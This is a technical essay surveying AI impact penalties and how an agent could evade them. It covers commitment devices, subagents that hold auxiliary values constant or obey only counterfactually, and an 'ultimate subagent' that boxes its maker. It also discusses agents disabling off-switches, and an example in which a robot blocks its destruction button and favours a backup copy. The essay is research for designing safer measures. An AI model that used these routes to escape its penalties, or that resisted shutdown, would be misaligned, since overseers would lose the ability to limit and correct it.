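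The threat works only if the robot would carry it out. Suppose someone pauses the robot on an upstream day and it then makes a new plan. Packing the vase earns 1 and breaking it earns nothing, so the robot packs it. If the penalty were based on a correct prediction of this, it would be 10 for speeding up the belt, and the robot would do better to wait. An agent can therefore lower its penalty this way if it runs a fixed policy, such as one that training has already settled, but not if it replans at every step.

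A replanning robot would need to commit itself in advance. Before an upstream day began, it would give up as much as 0.9 in value for a device that would smash the vase if the robot ever waited, because the device would raise the day's value from 0.9 to 1.8. This would turn the robot's intention into a physical arrangement, as in Armstrong's example, except that the device puts something of value at risk instead of blocking a direction of movement.

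### Fixing the comparison in advance

A designer can prevent both tricks by choosing the counterfactual before the agent acts and keeping it out of the agent's control. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a charge of this kind for software agents, based on insurance pricing. Before an agent takes an action with outside effects, the system estimates the risk of loss from the action and from a safe default. The default is to save a draft instead of sending an email, for example, or to prepare a payment for someone to approve instead of paying an invoice. The system charges the agent the difference if the action is riskier than the default, and gives it no credit if the action is safer.

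The contract fixes the default for each action in advance, so the operator cannot see the charge and then pick a default that lowers it. Both estimates also assume that the same fixed policy takes over afterwards. In the belt example, if that policy packed any vase that arrived, speeding up the belt would count as losing a whole vase, whatever the robot intended to do after waiting. Armstrong's robot would also gain nothing by blocking itself, unless the fixed policy involved going south.

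Chen proves that the underlying risk measure is time-consistent in a narrower sense than Armstrong's. If one outcome is certain to look at least as risky as another later, it must also look at least as risky now. This property concerns how the system ranks losses, not whether an agent would give up reward to restrict itself. The protection against self-restriction comes instead from the fixed default and the fixed policy. Chen gives proofs in the working paper and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

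A penalty based on a fixed policy can also miss an increase in the agent's power, a failure that AUP was designed to avoid. Suppose an agent disables its off-switch, and the fixed policy is to do nothing harmful afterwards. No loss follows whether or not the agent disables the switch, so the penalty is zero, although the agent has become much harder to control. Attainable utility reflects the change because it measures what the agent could do next. But this also gives the agent a reason to manipulate what it could do. Switching to a fixed policy makes the comparison impossible for the agent to influence, but gives up some protection against growing power.

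## Delegation to a subagent or to one's later self

A robot that blocks its own path lowers its penalty by giving up an ability. If another machine does the work, the robot may not have to give up anything. A delegate is anything that carries out an agent's plan in its place, either a subagent (a separate machine or program that the agent builds) or the agent's own later self.

In *Subagents and impact measures*, a sequence of forum posts from 2020, Armstrong argues that an agent can escape much of an impact penalty by building a subagent. He combined the early posts in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, where he works through the argument in a gridworld.

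### What the stepwise baseline leaves out

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, ∅ adds nothing to the penalty, whatever the deviation measure, because the actual and baseline states are then the same. Suppose an agent builds a subagent in n actions and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. Its total penalty is

d(s₁; s′₁) + d(s₂; s′₂) + … + d(sₙ; s′ₙ)

Nothing the subagent does after it is built enters this sum, so the penalty covers only the act of building it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that this holds exactly only in a deterministic world. In a random one, the penalty also reflects some of the world's randomness.

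Armstrong's gridworld again has a blue button for the task and a red one for the auxiliary reward, but now any robot that reaches a button earns its reward, and the parts for a second robot lie beside the first. If the first robot is seven squares from the red button, as before, its attainable utility with γ = 0.9 is about 0.48. Assembling the parts doesn't change the robot's position, so the value is the same with or without each step of the work. The robot then programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and act freely after that, attaches the subagent's legs, and switches it on. Because of the two idle turns, the quickest way to the red button is still for the first robot to walk there. Building the subagent therefore adds nothing to the penalty, because the attainable utility never changes.

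*In theory*, another post in the sequence, generalizes the trick. AUP penalizes the difference between Qᵢ(s, b) and Qᵢ(s, ∅), where b is the action of building the subagent. Both Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the agent will pursue auxiliary reward i from the next step on. So the agent programs the subagent to take itself apart if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary reward on the next turn, and otherwise to get on with the task. Under the Q-values' assumption, the subagent disappears and the two values are equal. But the agent never actually pursues the auxiliary reward, so the subagent stays.

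The subagent does not have to dismantle itself. Suppose the agent's attainable utility is 10 without a subagent, 12 with one that helps as much as possible and 3 with one that obstructs as much as possible. A subagent that helps with probability 7/9 and obstructs otherwise gives an expected value of 10. The subagent can adjust this probability separately for each auxiliary reward, because it sees which one the agent is pursuing.

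The construction is the weaker part of the argument. *In theory* assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action. If it takes many, a half-finished robot that the agent could still reprogram may raise the agent's attainable utility, so Armstrong recommends settling the policy first and building the machine around it. Construction also uses up materials, and the subagent would have to make up for their loss. He concedes that this part of the argument is the most open to criticism. His general reply, which is weak, is that nobody has proved the construction impossible, so a superintelligent agent should usually manage it. But the agent only needs a lower penalty than its other ways of doing the task would incur, not a penalty of zero, and few ordinary actions can adjust every auxiliary value as finely as an intelligent subagent could.

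### Indexical and non-indexical measures

The initial inaction baseline does not reset when the agent stops acting, so doing nothing no longer guarantees a penalty of zero. Whether a subagent still helps the agent reduce its penalty depends on what the deviation measure counts.

Attainable utility and relative reachability are indexical measures, meaning that they depend on what this particular agent could do. A non-indexical measure depends only on what happens in the world. Armstrong's example is "twenty billion questions", a measure from his earlier work that compares the expected values of a huge number of variables in the actual and baseline worlds. If one of the variables is the number of whole vases, a vase that the subagent breaks counts the same as one that the agent breaks, so the agent gains nothing by having a subagent break it.

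With an indexical measure, three quantities come apart once there is a subagent:

auxiliary reward the pair actually collects ≤ what the agent could collect ≤ what the pair could collect together

The agent's attainable utility lies between what the pair actually achieves and what it could achieve if both the agent and the subagent did their best. It assumes that the agent does its best and the subagent responds as programmed. The pair's actual result cannot be better than this, because the agent's actual policy is one of those it could have chosen.

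Suppose the subagent passes one square north of the red button on its way to the blue one and never turns south, so the pair collects nothing from the red button. The agent, seven squares away, could collect 0.48. If the subagent also tried, the pair could collect 0.9. A penalty on gains limits what the agent could collect by itself, and therefore what the pair actually collects, but not what the pair could collect if the subagent tried. Armstrong describes this as a shift from not having the power to do something to not doing it.

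The penalty still places some limit on the subagent. If the only way to the blue button runs over the red one, the agent's attainable utility rises as the subagent approaches the red button, because the agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The subagent then has to take another route. Armstrong shows how weak this limit is by changing the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross the button without causing a penalty by pausing on it for one extra turn. The agent would be penalized for crossing even if it planned to pause in the same way, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would stay for whichever number of turns gives the reward.

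To fix this by counting the subagent's abilities as well, the designer would need a general test for what a subagent is. Armstrong points out that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south.

Penalties on losses of attainable utility are harder to evade through delegation. If the agent's own attainable utility must stay at or above the baseline, then so must that of the agent and subagent together, because the pair can always do at least as much as the agent alone. In one example, the agent must give up its legs to build a mobile subagent. If the subagent is independent, the agent can no longer reach the red button or send the subagent there, so its attainable utility falls to zero and it incurs the penalty. If the subagent obeys orders, the agent can send it to the button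 and so keeps its attainable utility.

The agent benefits from a subagent it can't control when the penalty counts gains in attainable utility, but needs one it can control when the penalty counts losses. AUP counts both, and Armstrong's solution is partial obedience. The subagent takes the legs and stays within seven squares of the red button. If the agent orders it to the button, it always goes, but takes exactly seven turns to get there. This keeps the agent's attainable utility at 0.48.

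The table gives Armstrong's verdicts on whether a subagent neutralizes the penalty.

| Deviation measure | Stepwise baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | yes | no |
| Indexical, counting losses | yes | no |
| Indexical, counting gains | yes | mostly |

He concludes that subagents damage AUP more than relative reachability. AUP is meant to keep the agent from becoming powerful, and subagents defeat that purpose. Relative reachability still keeps states reachable, but only for the agent and its subagent. A subagent could lock everyone but its maker out of a room without making any state unreachable by this measure.

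### The exchange over rollouts

The "yes" entries for the stepwise baseline assume that the penalty measures effects only one step ahead. Krakovna objected in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that such a baseline misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents. If the designer adds inaction rollouts, the simulated future after the building step includes the subagent's later actions, so the penalty for building the subagent should reflect them.

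They were discussing an earlier example, in which certain squares give a robot the permanent ability to teleport. The red button is sealed off, so only a robot that can teleport could press it, and the agent's attainable utility for the button measures how close it is to being able to teleport. The subagent walks onto one of the squares, gains the ability and teleports to the blue button. Krakovna gave two reasons why a rollout would miss this: the auxiliary reward counted only the agent itself pressing the red button, and the subagent never went there. If the reward had counted a press by anyone, and the subagent had pressed the red button, the agent would have incurred a penalty at the step where it built the subagent.

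She inferred that an agent can build a subagent without penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary rewards, and that a designer can choose rewards that a subagent is bound to achieve. Her example is a reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. The rollout leaves that state if there is a subagent and otherwise stays in it.

Armstrong replied that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognize the starting state. That is enough in her example, but only because nothing else moves. In a house with people in it, the state changes in both simulated futures. The penalty may also be tiny, because AUP compares what the agent could attain. An agent that can leave the starting state in one move already has an attainable utility of 0.9 for a single reward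 of 1, so a subagent that leaves immediately raises it by only 0.1.

Armstrong's better reply was that showing a subagent triggers a penalty is not enough if every useful alternative triggers a larger one. Doing nothing forever will always have a lower penalty, but a designer who wants any work done will set λ low enough for the agent to act, and building a subagent may then be the lowest-penalty way to act. Krakovna accepted that this was the right comparison. She also agreed that a subagent in effect moves the agent from a stepwise baseline to an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does, and that this could benefit the agent on a winding road.

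In the earlier car example, with rollouts and absolute values, an agent that steers round twenty bends itself has a total penalty of 54.2. Suppose it instead uses its action at the first bend to switch on a subagent that drives the rest of the way. The rollout value is 10 after that action and 0 after doing nothing, so switching on the subagent adds 10 to the penalty. The agent then does nothing and adds no more. The penalty does register the subagent, as Krakovna said it would, but it is still much smaller than the penalty for driving.

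In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong tried to show that rollouts fail more completely. A rollout value is calculated by assuming that the agent follows a fixed policy for some number of turns and then pursues an auxiliary reward. The subagent could protect the auxiliary values while the agent seemed to be following the fixed policy, then act freely once the agent departed from it. Under the original formula, which averages each future before comparing them, the subagent would only have to match a single total. Krakovna asked for a worked example and said that, as far as she could see, the post did not answer her point that a subagent that actually achieves an auxiliary reward adds to the penalty. Armstrong replied that the penalty is almost entirely counterfactual, meaning that it depends on actions the agent will never take. He added that the agent could signal early on, perhaps through a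 very low-impact action, that it was not following the fixed policy. The exchange under the post ends with Armstrong promising to clarify further.

Armstrong's illustrated post concedes that the subagent cannot tell the simulated future from the real one if the rollout policy is to do nothing and the agent does nothing once the subagent is running. A signal from the agent does not solve this, because sending it incurs the penalty. One reader objected that if the robot spins round to release the subagent, the rollout after the spin shows the subagent going everywhere, while the rollout after waiting shows it behaving. Armstrong corrected the post and said in the comments that a designer should use the same policy for the baseline and the rollouts.

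Krakovna is right that ordinary inaction rollouts count a subagent's visible effects on the auxiliary values, and Armstrong is right that they do not count what the subagent becomes able to do. In the teleporter example, the subagent may not press the red button, but it may learn to teleport. Neither calculated, for any realistic task, whether building a subagent would have a lower penalty than doing the work directly.

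### The agent as its own delegate

Near the end of the illustrated post, Armstrong describes what he regards as the ultimate subagent, which he says is just the agent with fewer restrictions. The original agent sits in a box inside the subagent and never speaks. The subagent has promised to obey the agent's orders in circumstances that will never arise, and this promise holds the agent's attainable utilities at levels that keep the penalty low. Otherwise, the subagent has the same goal as the agent and can amass power freely.

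He then drops the second machine, since the robot can evade the penalty without one by blocking its own way south. On this view, the subagent is a tool for making very fine restrictions, and the limiting case of a delegate is the agent itself with fewer options.

The two cases share a mechanism, but a later self is a much less convenient delegate than a separate machine.

| | Separate subagent | The agent's later self |
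|---|---|---|
| Whose abilities an indexical measure counts | the original agent's | the later self's own |
| Are later actions penalized under the stepwise baseline? | no, if the agent does nothing | yes, each one |
| Does the earlier self keep control? | as much as it builds in | only through a device, a fixed policy or goals that stay the same |

The first row matters most. The agent's attainable utility rises sharply if its later self learns to teleport, because the later self is the agent, but it need not change if a subagent learns to. A robot that delegates to its later self can therefore hide a gain only by actually giving up or delaying some ability, as with the four-turn lock. A subagent can be free of any such restriction while the agent that built it stays still.

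The second row follows from the definition of the stepwise baseline, because a later self must act to do the work, and each of its actions is compared with ∅ again. The penalties may be small after a clever restriction, but they do not stop automatically.

In one respect, an agent has more control over a subagent than over its later self, because it can fix the subagent's program and so commit it to a plan. A later self may make a new plan and abandon the earlier one, which is how the replanning robot came to leave the front door open. The risk of fixing the program is that a faulty subagent will carry on despite the fault.

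The distinction between a subagent and a later self is also unclear in some cases. If a program copies itself to a second computer and then stops, the copy is, for practical purposes, its later self. A penalty that identifies the agent with the process on the first computer would treat the copy as a separate subagent and ignore its abilities. None of these papers settles which identification is correct, and an agent would do best under whichever one leaves the most abilities out of the penalty.

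### Using the agent's own reward

In Turner's version of the problem, an agent builds a machine that intervenes whenever the agent pursues an auxiliary reward and keeps its ability to earn that reward at the original level. In 2020 he proposed closing this loophole by replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. An agent seeks power because power helps with its task, so gaining power should raise its attainable utility for that task. A machine that held this value down would also limit how well the agent could do the task.

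After several refinements, his penalty was

λ · max(V_a − V_∅, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V_a is the task reward the agent could expect to collect from the next state onwards after taking action a, and V_∅ is the same quantity after doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. The formula ignores immediate reward and counts only increases in expected future reward, so that the agent may earn rewards as long as it does not become more able to earn them later.

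Armstrong's reply, which developed a point by the forum user Ofer, describes a way around this too. Suppose building a subagent takes five turns and is close to the best thing the agent could do for its task. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn before pursuing the task if it is ready on time, and to start at once if it is ready a turn late. Whether the agent continues building or pauses for a turn, work on the task starts at turn seven, so V_a equals V_∅ and no building step adds to the penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that the underlying fault is the agent's ability to restrict its own future. He thought the problem's persistence through every refinement was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the others.

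Krakovna and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the proposal for reasons unrelated to subagents. Krakovna thought that it set the task reward directly against the penalty, so that depending on λ the agent would either do nothing useful or simply maximize its reward. She credited this worry to Shah. The formula largely supports it. If neither the best available step nor doing nothing earns any reward yet, V(s) is γV_a and Q(s, ∅) is γV_∅, so the fraction is always 1/γ. With γ at 0.9, a job of ten moves with a reward of 1 at the end has nine such steps, for a discounted penalty of about 6.8λ against a discounted reward of 0.39. The agent does the job only if λ is below about 0.057. The total penalty is the same whether the nine steps take the agent across a room or into control of a laboratory. In a state where the agent could do either, the slower option would have a smaller penalty,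 so the formula does discriminate somewhat. But a λ that permits ordinary work of a given length also permits a takeover of the same length wherever a takeover is the only way to earn the reward.

Krakovna also doubted that the agent's own reward is a good measure of dangerous power. Her example is an AI system rewarded for designing viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would increase the penalty because it would make the system better at its task, but letting a virus escape and start a pandemic would add nothing to the penalty if the pandemic did not help the system design more viruses.

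Shah asked why limiting the agent's pursuit of its own reward should protect people's pursuit of theirs, given that the two rewards differ. It would have to do so by keeping the agent's power low, and he did not believe it would unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing. He also questioned whether it means anything to optimize for a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it mentions production capacity explicitly, and he was unsure whether repairing a broken machine or finding steel with fewer defects would count as increasing it. Turner still thought the idea had some merit but came to sympathize with the view that this version was not quite right.

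### Requiring subagents to inherit the limits

A designer can also allow the agent to create only subagents with the same restrictions. Nayebi takes this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025; published in workshop proceedings in 2026). A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five utilities with decreasing weights: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are meant to ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on any safety term.

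The low-impact term uses the stepwise inaction baseline. It averages

|E[uᵢ after ∅] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

over a set of auxiliary functions uᵢ, where the expectations reflect the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world. Nayebi presents this as an extension of AUP. By Armstrong's distinction, though, it is closer to a non-indexical measure, because each uᵢ is a function of the state and need not refer to what the agent could achieve. One suggested function is the chance that somebody else could switch the agent off within a given number of steps. The term looks one step ahead, so Armstrong's first argument should apply to it: once a subagent exists, an agent that does nothing adds nothing. Nayebi does not discuss that argument, and the framework does not rely on the low-impact term to restrain subagents.

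In Nayebi's multi-step setting, the agent has an explicit "spawn" action that starts a new process from given source code, weights or a prompt. The definition of corrigibility requires every such subagent to be corrigible too, in all later rounds. The multi-step theorem defines spawning so that each new agent inherits the original's values, so it assumes inheritance and does not show that the agent would choose it. The agent also has to wait for approval before it acts, which would let a person refuse a request to spawn.

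What the theorem establishes is that, if the learned utilities and the planning are only slightly wrong, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during T rounds is at most

ε · C · (γ⁻ᵀ − 1)/(γ⁻¹ − 1)

where ε combines the errors and C is larger when the safety margins are thin. The conditions are demanding. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. The smallest margin is never more than the fourth weight, and B is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi does not state this limit, but it follows from the definitions. With γ at 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for 1% of its value, and over ten rounds the last factor in the bound is about 1.1 billion. If the errors are exactly zero, the bound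 is zero too. With realistic errors, it says almost nothing about a subagent that runs for long.

The failure event in the theorem covers only the assistant's own moves. If each of 100 subagents independently had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 9.5%. A designer would therefore need a bound on the chance that the assistant or any of its subagents fails.

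The inheritance rule applies only to actions that the designer's model treats as creating a subagent, and ordinary actions can create one. Armstrong's robot assembles its subagent from parts on the floor, using ordinary movements. Nayebi's list of possible actions includes writing as well as spawning, and an agent might write a program that some other process later runs. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate corrigibility. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, so a designer could at least do this for a suspicious program before letting it run.

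### Counting people's options instead

All the indexical measures above count what the agent can do, in the hope that this indicates what will be left for people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that AUP and relative reachability both take the agent's perspective, and they measure people's abilities directly instead. Their robot has no task reward and tends to choose actions that increase a long-term total of human power.

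For each person h and each possible goal g, they estimate C, the discounted probability that h will attain g, given a model of how people behave and what the robot will do. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²

if we use their suggested exponent of 2. Ignoring discounting, someone who can choose among four goals and be certain of success has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a locked door rules out two of the goals, 1 bit remains. If all four stay open but each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 and the person has 0 bits. The formula for combining people gives extra weight to those with little power, so taking a bit from a weak person to give it to a strong one lowers the total.

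Using a subagent would do little to help the robot avoid this measure. The person loses 1 bit when the door is locked, whether the robot or a subagent locked it. The measure also involves no comparison with ∅, so the robot cannot reset anything by doing nothing. These are inferences from the formulas. The paper models one robot and a population of humans, and no situation analysed in its main text involves a robot that builds another.

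Heitzig and Potham's closest result to delegation is about commitments. They show that their robot would commit to a policy in advance if it could, because people can attain more of their goals when they know how it will react. Their robot would restrict itself openly and to people's benefit, whereas Armstrong's does so to lower a number that nobody else cares about.

But the objective does not directly limit the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than it gives to people, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand, and they consider it debatable whether this would be a problem. In one of their examples, the robot usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing the robot permanently would leave the person with less power. The same reasoning seems to favour building a backup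 copy. The copy would count in the robot's favour as long as people could do more with it than without it, whereas AUP is at least designed to discourage building one.

The calculation also depends on the robot's model of the world and of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce models that are convenient but wrong, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. To guard against dependence on the system, they suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power. A designer could extend that assumption to every subagent the robot builds. A subagent that could do great harm if it failed would then lower the expected total as soon as it was switched on, provided the model represented it as something that could fail.
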